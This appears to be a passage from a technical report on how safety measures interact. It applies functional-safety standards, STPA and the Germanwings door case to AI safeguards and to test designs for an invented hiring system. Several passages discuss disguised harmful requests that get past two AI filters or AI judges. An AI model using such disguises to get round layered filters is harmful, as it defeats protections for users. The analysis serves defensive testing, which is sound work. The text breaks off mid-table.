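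Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Functional safety* defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A valve that closes when the pressure gets too high provides functional safety. A thicker pipe also makes an explosion less likely, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything.

The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and programmable safety equipment in any industry and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Many industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, according to itemis' *IEC 61508 (Basic Standard for Functional Safety)*.

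### Two sensors with one weakness

A common-cause failure is what earlier sections called a shared failure, such as a broken loudspeaker that silences two hospital alarms. IEC 61508 requires engineers to account for these failures when they estimate how often a safety function will fail.

Suppose a tank has two pressure sensors, and each fails to give a warning 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. The usual way to correct this figure is the beta-factor model, which splits each sensor's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable both sensors, and the rest occur independently. If each sensor fails with probability p, then

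chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Each sensor also fails independently 0.9% of the time, which adds 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both sensors fail | Compared with independence |
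|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 5% | 0.059% | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 20% | 0.206% | 21 times |

The difference is large enough to change the system's grade. For equipment that acts only occasionally, a SIL 3 function may fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function between 0.1% and 1%. Judged by failure rate alone, the two sensors would qualify for SIL 3 if their failures were independent, but only for SIL 2 if β is 10%.

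Adding sensors does little to prevent failures from shared causes. If failures were independent, a third sensor would cut the chance of total failure from 0.01% to 0.0001%. With β at 10% and shared causes that disable all three, it would cut the chance only from 0.108% to 0.100%. An engineer would reduce the risk far more by removing a shared cause, for example by mounting the sensors in different places or buying them from different makers.

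The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* reports that IEC 61508 suggests values from 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and from 1% to 10% for field equipment such as sensors and valves. Engineers choose a value with a checklist that gives credit for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training.

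Experience on oil and gas installations suggests that engineers have often chosen values that are too low. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations and discussed the failures with the staff. They counted the dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed and recorded how many shared a root cause with other failures.

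| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Failures with a shared cause | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

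The suggested β is lower than the raw share of failures because it describes a single pair of devices. A cause that disables four valves on a platform may not disable both valves in any particular pair. Every suggested value is still at least about double the earlier one, and all exceed 10%, the top of the standard's range. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for systems with backups may have been too optimistic. The figures are uncertain because some installations had no common-cause failures for certain equipment while others had many.

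The standards also explain why two devices fail together. They distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which is what exposes several devices to that cause. If one technician miscalibrates every level sensor on a tank, the mistake is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. When a disguise gets past two AI filters, the disguise is the root cause, and shared training data may be the coupling factor. A developer may not be able to anticipate every disguise, but can usually find out whether the filters share training data.

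Developers should also record partial failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives two definitions of a common-cause failure. IEC 61508 counts only those that lead to the failure of the whole system, while the nuclear industry counts any two components that fail together from a shared cause. If one trick gets past two of an AI system's three filters but the third prevents any harm, only the nuclear definition counts the failure, which is a useful warning about the first two filters.

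### Keeping faults from spreading

ISO 26262 uses a broader term, dependent failures. The term covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes another fail. Hauge and colleagues deliberately left cascading failures out of their study, so β provides little information about them.

Under the standard, two elements are free from interference if no cascading failure between them could violate a safety requirement. They are independent only if there are also no dangerous common-cause failures. For example, two brake controllers in separate boxes may be free from interference, but they are not independent if both rely on one battery.

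Suppose a car's braking software and its entertainment software run on the same computer. A fault in the entertainment software could affect the brakes in several ways:

- It overwrites part of the memory that the braking software uses.
- It keeps the processor busy, so the brake command comes too late.
- It corrupts or delays messages on a shared connection.

Engineers have a standard defence against each kind of interference. They can use hardware to keep other software out of the brakes' memory, reserve processor time for braking, and attach a check value to each message so that the receiver can detect corruption. Testers can then introduce a fault into the entertainment software and confirm that the brakes still work.

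Carmakers also have a financial reason to do this. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. If software with different grades runs together, the carmaker must either develop all of it to the highest grade or show that the lower-graded parts cannot interfere with the higher-graded ones. Proving separation is usually cheaper than developing an entertainment system as carefully as a braking system. A similar rule lets a carmaker divide a strict requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower grade, but only if it can show that they are sufficiently independent.

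The EU AI Act's duty to give interactions "due consideration" creates no such incentive, because a provider saves nothing by proving that its safeguards are separate. But the case for the carmakers' rule rests more on its design than on evidence of its results, since there seem to be no public data on how well carmakers' analyses predict real interference.

The phrase "freedom from interference" also covers less than it seems to, because it refers only to cascading failures, which start with a fault. AI safeguards often interfere with each other when each is working correctly. On Claude Fable 5, zero data retention works as its designers intended but clashes with the pattern search, and an analyst who looked only for faults that spread would miss the clash.

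### Hazards from protective measures

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires designers to check whether each protective measure they add creates a new hazard or increases another risk, even when there is no fault. They add any new hazard to their list and treat it like the others. ISO 14971 sets a similar duty for medical devices.

For example, a powered guard that keeps hands away from a blade could crush a finger as it closes. A fixed guard avoids this, but if it slows cleaning, workers may remove it and leave it off. Both problems can occur even when the software and motor work perfectly, so the designer finds them by asking how the guard affects the people around it.

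ISO is revising the standard. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, voters rejected two drafts, and a third went out for comment in August 2026. The third draft leaves the diagram of the risk-reduction process unchanged and adds a sentence requiring designers to adequately reduce the risk from any additional hazard that a guard or protective device creates.

The draft also adds AI to the standard's scope and tells designers to consider "unintended self-developing behaviour" of AI when they identify hazards. IBF Solutions warns readers not to expect much specific guidance on AI. But the check on protective measures could also cover an AI safeguard. If a manufacturer retrains a robot's vision system to recognise people more reliably, it could ask whether the robot now stops so often that workers switch the system off. The Commission still has to write AI requirements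 into the EU's machinery law, and this check would give it a clearer model than Article 9(4) of the AI Act.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts that all work. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose software prevented the pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft after it lands, and are dangerous to use in flight. The software detected a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and their speed. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, and the software treated the aircraft as still flying. The safeguard against using the reversers in flight therefore kept the pilots from using them on the ground, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

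An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they give and the information they receive.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe command, and what could stop a safe command from taking effect.

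In step 3, the analyst considers whether a controller might fail to give a needed command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or let it last too long or stop too soon. Step 4 includes conflicting commands from different controllers. In the runway accident, the pilots commanded the reversers to open while the software kept them closed.

Leveson and Thomas don't let an analyst skip an unsafe command just because another safeguard should prevent the harm. The analyst can't know whether that safeguard would work in a given situation before examining the situation.

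The STPA handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, and that it cost less. Leveson developed the method, and the handbook deliberately omits references to the studies, which weakens this evidence. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can show that two safeguards may conflict but not how often they will.

### Germanwings flight 9525

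On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its report *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot, who was seriously ill, had crashed the aircraft deliberately while alone in the cockpit.

The captain left the cockpit during the cruise. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend, and he kept the door locked. Over the next ten minutes, the cockpit voice recorder picked up a request to enter, four calls from the cabin, and violent blows on the door, but nobody got in. BEA found no failure in the aircraft's systems that could have contributed to the crash.

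After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators had required airlines to install stronger cockpit doors. On this aircraft, a crew member outside could request entry with a normal code, and a pilot could then unlock the door. If the pilots had collapsed, the crew member could enter an emergency code. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. The switch protected the pilots from a hijacker who had learned the code, but it could also keep out a captain who had left the cockpit.

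#### What an earlier analysis could have shown

After the first rules, the regulators made changes to deal with problems the door could create in a sudden loss of cabin pressure, a pilot's collapse, a rescue after a crash, or a fault in the lock. But they assumed that the threat would come from outside the cockpit, and BEA found that they had not fully considered one from inside. FlightGlobal's *Flightdeck doors highlight the safety/security dilemma*, an opinion piece, adds that before 2001 the industry had usually treated security as a matter for the ground and safety as a matter for the air.

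They had some reason to consider a threat from inside. BEA lists several earlier crashes that a pilot caused, or may have caused, deliberately. In 1994, a captain in Morocco flew an aircraft into the ground, killing 44 people. In 1999, an EgyptAir co-pilot put an aircraft into a dive while alone in the cockpit. The captain got back in and tried to regain control, but all 217 people on board died. Investigators could not determine why the co-pilot had done it. A stronger door could have kept that captain out. In November 2013, a Mozambican airliner crashed in Namibia after its co-pilot had left the cockpit. The voice recorder captured repeated knocking as someone tried to get in.

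An analyst who applied step 3 of STPA to the LOCK switch could have written the following table before any of the locked-door crashes.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | A hijacker enters the emergency code and gets in |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The pilot inside is the threat, and the person who could help is outside |
| Someone gives it too late | The 15 seconds have passed, and a hijacker has opened the door |
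| It lasts too long | The pilot locks the door and then collapses, and the keypad stays disabled for up to five minutes |

The second row describes the Germanwings crash. Finding that hazard required only asking when locking the cockpit door would be dangerous, not new technology or a prediction about a particular pilot.

The analysis would not have shown how to solve the problem. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, a captain who was behaving erratically left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code. A door that any pilot could open from outside would have been dangerous on that flight. BEA considered fingerprint readers, keys, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the pilots' side. It concluded that these designs would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and recommended no change to the door. Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton (2018) applied an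 extended form of STPA to such events in *The System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP)* and still described the door as a trade-off.

However, an earlier analysis could have led to another safeguard. Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. Airlines in many countries already did this, so it was feasible before 2015. BEA thought a second person might unlock the door or discourage a pilot from crashing deliberately, but could not fully prevent such an act. It also warned that letting another person into the cockpit could create a new security risk, so this safeguard needed the same kind of analysis as the door.

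Medical confidentiality was another safeguard with a side effect. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed the co-pilot with a possible psychosis, but none of the people treating him informed the authorities. Confidentiality encourages patients to seek treatment, but here it also kept information from the system that checks whether pilots are fit to fly. That system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, even though they could lose their licence and income if they did.

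BEA recommended changes to medical checks, financial protection for pilots and the rules on confidentiality. It asked that they all take effect together because carrying out only some could be counterproductive. For example, stricter medical checks alone might give pilots more reason to hide an illness.

### What the standards for functional safety and AI say

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety equipment but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes according to whether developers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them, can reach the same goals with additional methods, or have no known way to reach those goals. A large language model that performed a safety function would probably fall into the last class.

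The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that operates near one. The easiest case is an AI component that the developer has separated so that it can't affect the safety function. If AI takes part in the safety function, one option is to surround it with a conventional program that keeps its output within fixed limits or switches to a backup. For example, an AI controller might choose the speed of a robot arm while a simple program enforces a maximum.

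This arrangement makes shared failures less likely, since the AI and the conventional program work in different ways. Yang's experiment on AI agents gives some support to this, because fixed rules caught many of the harmful actions that an AI judge missed. But writing a rule that recognises every dangerous chemistry question is harder than setting a maximum speed. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to include requirements.

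ISO/PAS 8800, also published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Like ISO 26262, it addresses hardware faults and development errors, but it also addresses AI whose output isn't good enough even though nothing has broken. A carmaker that relies on two neural networks to check each other still has to consider dependent failures under ISO 26262. If the same contractor labelled the training images for both networks and missed people in wheelchairs, both networks may fail to detect them.

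None of these documents was written for a chatbot with a bias correction, a privacy filter and a content filter. Functional safety is mainly about physical harm, so it would usually not cover a clash between safeguards that leaks email addresses or makes a hiring tool less fair.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

Safeguards outside the model are the easiest to treat like car software. A developer can run a content filter on a separate computer, with separate parameters, and test what happens when something else fails. It can also check whether the system waits for an overloaded filter or sends the reply unchecked, and whether the filter receives all of a very long prompt. Carmakers ask the same questions about timing and communication in brakes.

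Safeguards trained into the model can't be separated in this way. Refusal training, bias correction and unlearning all change the same set of parameters, and no hardware can reserve some of them for refusals. The closest thing to a partition is Meng and colleagues' method of freezing neurons, which works only on side effects the developer already knows about.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as a single component may seem to reduce interactions but leaves a vast number of them inside that component. ISO 26262's rule for mixed software suggests a sensible approach for developers that can't show that two trained safeguards are separate. They could treat the two as one and retest both whenever they change either.

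#### Failure rates depend on the input

The beta-factor model is also harder to use for AI. Sensors fail because of wear, weather and maintenance mistakes, and engineers can estimate how often these occur. But if an AI filter misses 1% of harmful requests, that rate holds only for a particular mix of requests. Leveson and Thomas argue more generally that this kind of calculation is wrong to assume software fails at random.

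Suppose 1% of harmful requests use a disguise that works well against two filters. The figures are invented.

| Type of request | Share of harmful requests | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Disguised | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 0.81% |

Within each type of request, the filters fail independently. Over all requests, though, 0.81% get past both filters, which is 81 times what a developer would get by multiplying 1% by 1%. An attacker who learns about the disguise will use it every time. The joint failure rate will then rise to 81% without any change to the filters, so no fixed β can describe both situations.

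β values from industrial equipment would also be too low in at least one measured case. For the two AI judges in Yang's experiment, a β of 10% predicts that 1.9% of harmful actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. Matching that result takes a β of nearly 50%. Developers can still use the formula to see how much a shared weakness would matter, but they have to measure joint failures on their own system and repeat the measurement when attackers change their methods.

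Evidence from another system can be misleading for the same reason. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already performed well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. An AI company that reuses a filter's test results after changing the model behind it takes a similar risk.

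#### Where STPA helps

STPA needs neither a failure rate nor a physical partition, so it is easier to apply to AI. On Claude Fable 5, for example, the command to delete a prompt is unsafe if it comes too early, before the pattern search has examined the prompt together with later ones. An analyst would find this clash at step 3, and the wording suggests a solution, which is to delete the prompt only after the search finishes.

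The method is much less useful for safeguards that interact only inside the model. A control diagram can show that a developer applies both adversarial training and a watermark, but not whether one will weaken the other, because nobody gives a conflicting command while the system is running. The developer has to train the model with both safeguards to find out.

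## How can interactions be tested when there are many combinations?

A company with six safeguards can switch them on and off in 64 combinations, but it can answer most practical questions by testing 6 to 32 of them. The expense often depends less on the number of combinations than on how many test cases the company runs on each one or how many models it has to retrain.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that sorts job applications. It builds three safeguards into the model during training: a bias correction, differentially private training ("private training"), and adversarial training against applications worded to fool the model ("robustness training"). Three others operate outside the model: a program that explains each score, a log, and a human reviewer who checks rejections. Six safeguards make 15 pairs and 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The system and all its figures are invented.

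### Leave-one-out testing

A leave-one-out test of the hiring system takes seven configurations. One has all six safeguards on, and each of the other six has a different safeguard off. The table gives the results for data leakage, one of the risks the company measures.

| Configuration | Data leakage |
|---|---|
| All six on | 7% |
| No bias correction | 5% |
| No private training | 20% |
| No robustness training | 7% |
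| No explanations | 7% |
| No logging | 7% |
| No human review | 7% |

Private training prevents a lot of leakage, and the bias correction increases leakage by two percentage points. A regulator would want to know these effects because they occur in the system that customers will use. But the table doesn't show why the bias correction increases leakage. It might leak data by itself or make private training less effective.

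Testing an eighth configuration, with both the bias correction and private training off, would distinguish these explanations. If leakage is 18% there, the bias correction adds two points with or without private training (from 18% to 20% without it, and from 5% to 7% with it), so the increase is a side effect of the bias correction. If leakage is 20%, the bias correction adds nothing when private training is off, so the two points it adds when private training is on come from interference.

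Leave-one-out testing can also miss a harm that two safeguards both cause. Suppose robustness training and explanations each give an attacker the same clue, and either one is enough to raise leakage from 4% to 7%. Removing only one leaves leakage at 7%, so both look harmless in the table. The company would have to remove both to see leakage fall to 4%. Adding all 15 configurations with two safeguards off, for a total of 22, would reveal every such case involving two safeguards.

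### Covering arrays

A pairwise covering array is a set of configurations in which every pair of safeguards appears in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six configurations are enough for six safeguards. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains how to build the mirror image of the array below.

| Configuration | Bias correction | Private training | Robustness training | Explanations | Logging | Human review |
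|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 5 | Off | Off | On | On | Off | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | Off | On | On | Off |

All the safeguards are on in the first configuration. Each is on in exactly two of the other five, and no two safeguards have the same two, so for any two safeguards, each is on somewhere without the other. Both are also off in at least one of the five, because each is on in only two. Five configurations contain ten different pairs, so the same method works for up to ten safeguards.

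This design is good for finding faults. If the explanation program crashes whenever nobody is assigned to review an application, configurations 5 and 6 will both crash. The design is much less useful for measuring leakage. Configurations 3 and 4 differ in three safeguards, so a tester can't tell which one caused a difference between them. The bias correction and robustness training are on together only in configuration 1, where every other safeguard is also on. The company would want to estimate 22 quantities (a baseline, six separate effects and 15 pairwise effects), and six measurements can't determine them.

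#### How many factors does a failure involve?

The case for testing pairs of settings or inputs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* reports that in a NASA database, a single setting or input triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Other programs followed a similar pattern, reaching 100% with combinations of up to four to six. But in a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, single values caused only about 40% of failures and pairs another 30%. NIST warns that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more.

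Slides published by NASA (2012) suggest that the difference may arise because most of the simple faults in programs with millions of users have already been fixed, leaving a larger share of complicated ones. If that is right, pairwise tests will become less useful to an AI company as it fixes the obvious clashes. In Lawrence and colleagues' table, covering every set of three safeguards takes 12 configurations, and covering every set of four takes 21.

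The evidence is limited even for software. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data from six studies "certainly not conclusive", and in one of those studies the researchers had planted the errors themselves. AI safeguards also fail differently. A software fault usually appears every time the right conditions occur, but a weakened safeguard may only raise leakage from, say, 5% to 7%. The wording of an attack matters too, so a harmful failure may occur only when two particular safeguards are combined with an unusual prompt.

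A company that can't run a full covering array can still count how many combinations its tests include. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, proposes this count for any set of tests. The 15 pairs of safeguards have 60 on-off states. The leave-one-out test covers 45 of them, or 75%, missing only the 15 in which both safeguards are off. Testing the model with no safeguards and then with each safeguard alone also covers 45, but misses the 15 in which both are on. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same coverage even though only one includes the cases that matter most.

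### Factorial designs

A full factorial design runs all 64 configurations. A half-fraction runs 32, such as those with an even number of safeguards on. To study the bias correction and private training, the company sorts the 32 results into four groups of eight: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Within each group, each of the other safeguards is on in exactly half of the configurations, so its separate effect cancels out. The company can then calculate the interaction contrast from the four group averages. It can reuse the same 32 results for all 15 pairs of safeguards.

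The smaller design can't separate certain effects, a problem called aliasing. The contrast for any pair also includes any joint effect of the other four safeguards. Engineers usually assume that these four-way effects are small. A design with only 16 configurations would be too small to estimate all 15 pair effects, because 16 measurements can't determine 22 quantities.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a half-fraction to study five ways of improving a small language model. These were not safeguards, but they also produced many combinations to test. The study trained 16 of the 32 combinations twice each and measured each model's error in predicting text. Adding a component called a gate reduced the error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate made almost no difference (an increase of 0.0018 ± 0.0043, corrected for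 15 comparisons), so a developer who tested it alone would have overestimated its benefit.

The study's half-fraction design left two questions open. The gate seemed to interact with a new training algorithm, but the effect could equally have come from the other three changes acting together. Sengupta also couldn't tell whether removing the gate from the best model would improve it, because the chosen half didn't include that configuration.

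The hiring company would have the same problem if it ran only the configurations with an even number of its six safeguards on, because each leave-one-out configuration has five on. It can avoid this by running the 32 configurations with an odd number on, which include all six leave-one-out configurations, plus the finished system. Those 33 configurations give it both kinds of result.

| Design | Configurations | Model versions to train | What it can show | What it can miss |
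|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished system only | 1 | 1 | Whether each risk is within its limit | Which safeguard caused a problem |
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 4 | What each safeguard adds to or takes from each risk in the finished system | Which other safeguard is involved, and harms that two safeguards both cause |
| Leave-one-out and leave-two-out | 22 | 7 | How each pair interacts in the finished system | Effects that need three safeguards |
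| Pairwise covering array | 6 | 6 | That some combination breaks the system | How large an effect is |
| Half-fraction | 32 | 8 | How each pair interacts on average | Effects in the finished system, unless the company adds the missing configurations |

The number of configurations is a poor guide to how much work a test takes. Only three of the safeguards are trained in, so eight trained versions of the model are enough to test all 64 combinations. The covering array has the fewest configurations of the designs that compare safeguards, but it needs more trained versions than the leave-one-out test.

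### How many test cases?

The next problem is telling a real change from chance. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in leakage from 5% to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Guidelines from Wharton (2021), the business school, call 80% a frequent benchmark. The number of cases in each configuration is roughly

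n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.02 is the rise to detect.

If the company makes 15 such comparisons and nothing is wrong, it has about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 15, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.94 and the required sample to about 4,000 cases per configuration. A leave-one-out test would then take 28,000 cases. Doubling the number of comparisons to 30 would raise the required sample only to about 4,500 cases per configuration.

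#### Why an interaction contrast needs more

An interaction contrast takes more cases to test than a simple comparison because it combines the chance variation of four measurements instead of two. To distinguish the two explanations for the bias correction, the company has to tell whether leakage without either safeguard is 18%, which would make the contrast zero, or 20%, which would make it two points. Two of the four leakage rates are also around 20%, where results vary more than at 5%. Detecting a two-point contrast therefore takes about 34,000 cases in total, or 8,500 per configuration, compared with 4,400 in total for the simple comparison.

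Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, which makes them even harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that with the same total number of cases, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to the standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it equally well takes 4² = 16 times the sample. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, four times the sample is enough.

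According to the same post, a study with 80% power to detect an effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half its size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A test that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards are compatible, unless the company can show that the test was large enough.

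The half-fraction helps here because every case contributes to every comparison. About 34,000 cases spread over its 32 configurations would estimate all 15 contrasts as precisely as a four-configuration test of the same size would estimate the contrast for one pair, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The leave-one-out test requires less testing because it doesn't estimate contrasts.

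#### Same cases, separate trainings

The company can run fewer tests if it uses the same requests in every configuration. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment with layered safeguards, the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. If two configurations are tested on different requests, one may look safer only because its requests were easier to block. With the same requests, the company can count the attempts whose result changes between configurations. If 3% succeed only with the bias correction on and 1% only with it off, about 800 attempts in each configuration are enough, instead of 2,200.

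However, the attempts have to be reasonably different. Running 100 prompts 22 times each also produces 2,200 results, but most of the repeats would add little information. The attacks must also be strong enough to reveal the harm, because a larger sample can't fix a test that only counts refusals.

Two models trained in the same way may still leak at different rates, and testing each model on more cases can't correct for this. Waheed and colleagues repeated each setting five or ten times for this reason. With five repeats, the hiring company would train 20 models for a leave-one-out test and 40 for a half-fraction. That may be realistic for a small model that scores applications, but hardly for a large language model.

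Repeats can also reveal effects that would otherwise look like noise. When Sengupta estimated the noise from a single set of runs, only three of the five changes stood out. Repeated runs showed that the noise was about a sixth of that estimate, so a fourth change and several interactions stood out too.

### Which pairs to test first

Fifteen pairs may be too many for a small company, so it can narrow the list before running experiments. It can ask of each pair whether anyone has predicted or observed a conflict, whether the two safeguards share a component, and how much harm a conflict would do. For the hiring system, part of the list might look like this:

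| Pair | Reason to expect a conflict | Shared component | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training and bias correction | Added noise affects small groups most | Model parameters | Unfair rejections | Test |
| Private training and robustness training | Robustness training can expose training records | Model parameters | Leaked applicant data | Test |
| Bias correction and robustness training | None known | Model parameters | Unfair rejections | Test |
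| Explanations and human review | A convincing explanation may hide a mistake | Reviewers' attention | Nobody corrects a wrong rejection | Test with reviewers |
| Private training and logging | The log may store the data that training protects | Applicants' data | Leaked applicant data | Read the design documents |
| Robustness training and logging | None known | None | Missing log entries | Leave until later |

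Nobody predicted a conflict in the third pair, but it is on the list because both safeguards change the same parameters and a conflict would cause serious harm. Def\Con, the four-question method described earlier, is quick enough to use on all 15 pairs. But it missed three of eight conflicts in its main test, so the company shouldn't drop a high-stakes pair only because Def\Con predicts no conflict.

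Each pair chosen for testing adds one configuration to the leave-one-out test, the one with both safeguards off. The four tests in the table would bring the total from 7 to 11. A company that prefers a factorial design may also be able to use fewer than 32 configurations. Grömping's *Creating clear designs* describes an algorithm that either finds a design in which the effects of the chosen pairs can be separated from those of other pairs and single safeguards, or establishes that none exists.

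The company should also test one or two of the pairs it dropped, chosen at random. If the safeguards in either pair conflict, the company was probably too optimistic in its reasons for dropping the others.

### When a safeguard can't be switched off

The company can switch off explanations and logging by changing a setting. It should do this in a test environment with old or artificial applications, so that no real applicant goes through a system with missing safeguards. The other four safeguards are harder to remove.

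Some safeguards, such as private training, are built in during training, so switching one off means training another model without it. If that costs too much, the company can train a much smaller model with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard conflicts with another in the small model, the company learns that the two can clash and where to look in the real model. The clash may differ in size or even direction there, since Meng and colleagues saw a side effect reverse between two sizes of Llama. For the same reason, finding no conflict in the small model doesn't rule one out in the large model.

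Another substitute is a saved copy of the real model from just before the company added a safeguard. Comparing it with the next saved copy shows what that step changed, if the company did nothing else in between. This works well for the last safeguard added but less well for earlier ones, because later training may have strengthened or erased their effects. If the company added the bias correction first and robustness training second, the saved copies can't show how the final model would behave with robustness training alone.

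A company can also train versions of the model with the safeguard set weaker or stronger. If leakage rises steadily as the bias correction gets stronger, the correction is probably responsible. But the company can draw conclusions only about the range of strengths it tested. In Waheed and colleagues' experiments on stolen models, the effect of adversarial training depended on both its strength and the dataset.

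A program can't show whether explanations make human reviewers less careful, so the company needs a study with people. It could put known mistakes into a set of applications, show explanations with a random half of the applications, and count how many mistakes the reviewers catch in each half. Suppose they catch 80% without explanations and 70% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study needs about 290 planted mistakes in each half. If only one application in ten contains a mistake, to keep reviewers from becoming unusually alert, they have to read about 5,800 applications. At five minutes each, that takes nearly 500 hours.

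Even this figure is a minimum, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar, and it covers only a simple comparison. To test whether the bias correction changes the effect of explanations, the company would need four groups and more reviewers. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number of participants needed depends on the shape of the interaction, such as whether one factor cancels the other's effect or only reduces it.

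Old records of reviewers' decisions are a cheaper source of evidence. They can show how often reviewers overrule the system, and whether this changed after the company added explanations. But the applications or the staff may have changed at the same time, so the records can suggest a cause without establishing it. Testing with an AI model in place of the reviewer can reveal practical faults, such as a queue that sends too many cases to one person, but it provides no good evidence about how tired or trusting people behave.

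A company that builds its hiring tool on another firm's model may be unable to retrain the model or remove its safeguards. It can still measure all the risks before and after adding each of its own safeguards. These tests show how its additions change the model as delivered, including whether they make it leak more information or refuse fewer harmful requests. They can't show which of the supplier's safeguards has failed, or whether those safeguards were already interfering with each other.

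The supplier could run the missing configurations and share the results. Those results would apply to the version and settings it tested, but not necessarily to the model after the customer trains it further. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, the customer also has to measure the "before" and "after" configurations at about the same time. Otherwise it may blame its own bias correction for a change the supplier made.

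## What could a requirement say so that an auditor can check it?

An auditor can check a requirement on interactions between safeguards if it specifies who must act, which system and safeguards it covers, what result counts as a failure, what evidence must exist, and what happens after a failure. The "due consideration" clause in Article 9(4) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what result counts as a failure, which is the most important of these.

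### What makes a requirement checkable

Accountants have long dealt with this problem, and several researchers have adapted their methods to AI. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, say that audit criteria must be conditions an auditor can verify or observe, and must lead to an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can obtain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Nobody can check this until the firm states which policy and period it means, which records count as evidence, who writes them, and how to decide whether the claim is true. A legal requirement also needs someone responsible for meeting it and a penalty or other consequence if they don't.

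| Element | Does Article 9(4) have it? |
|---|---|
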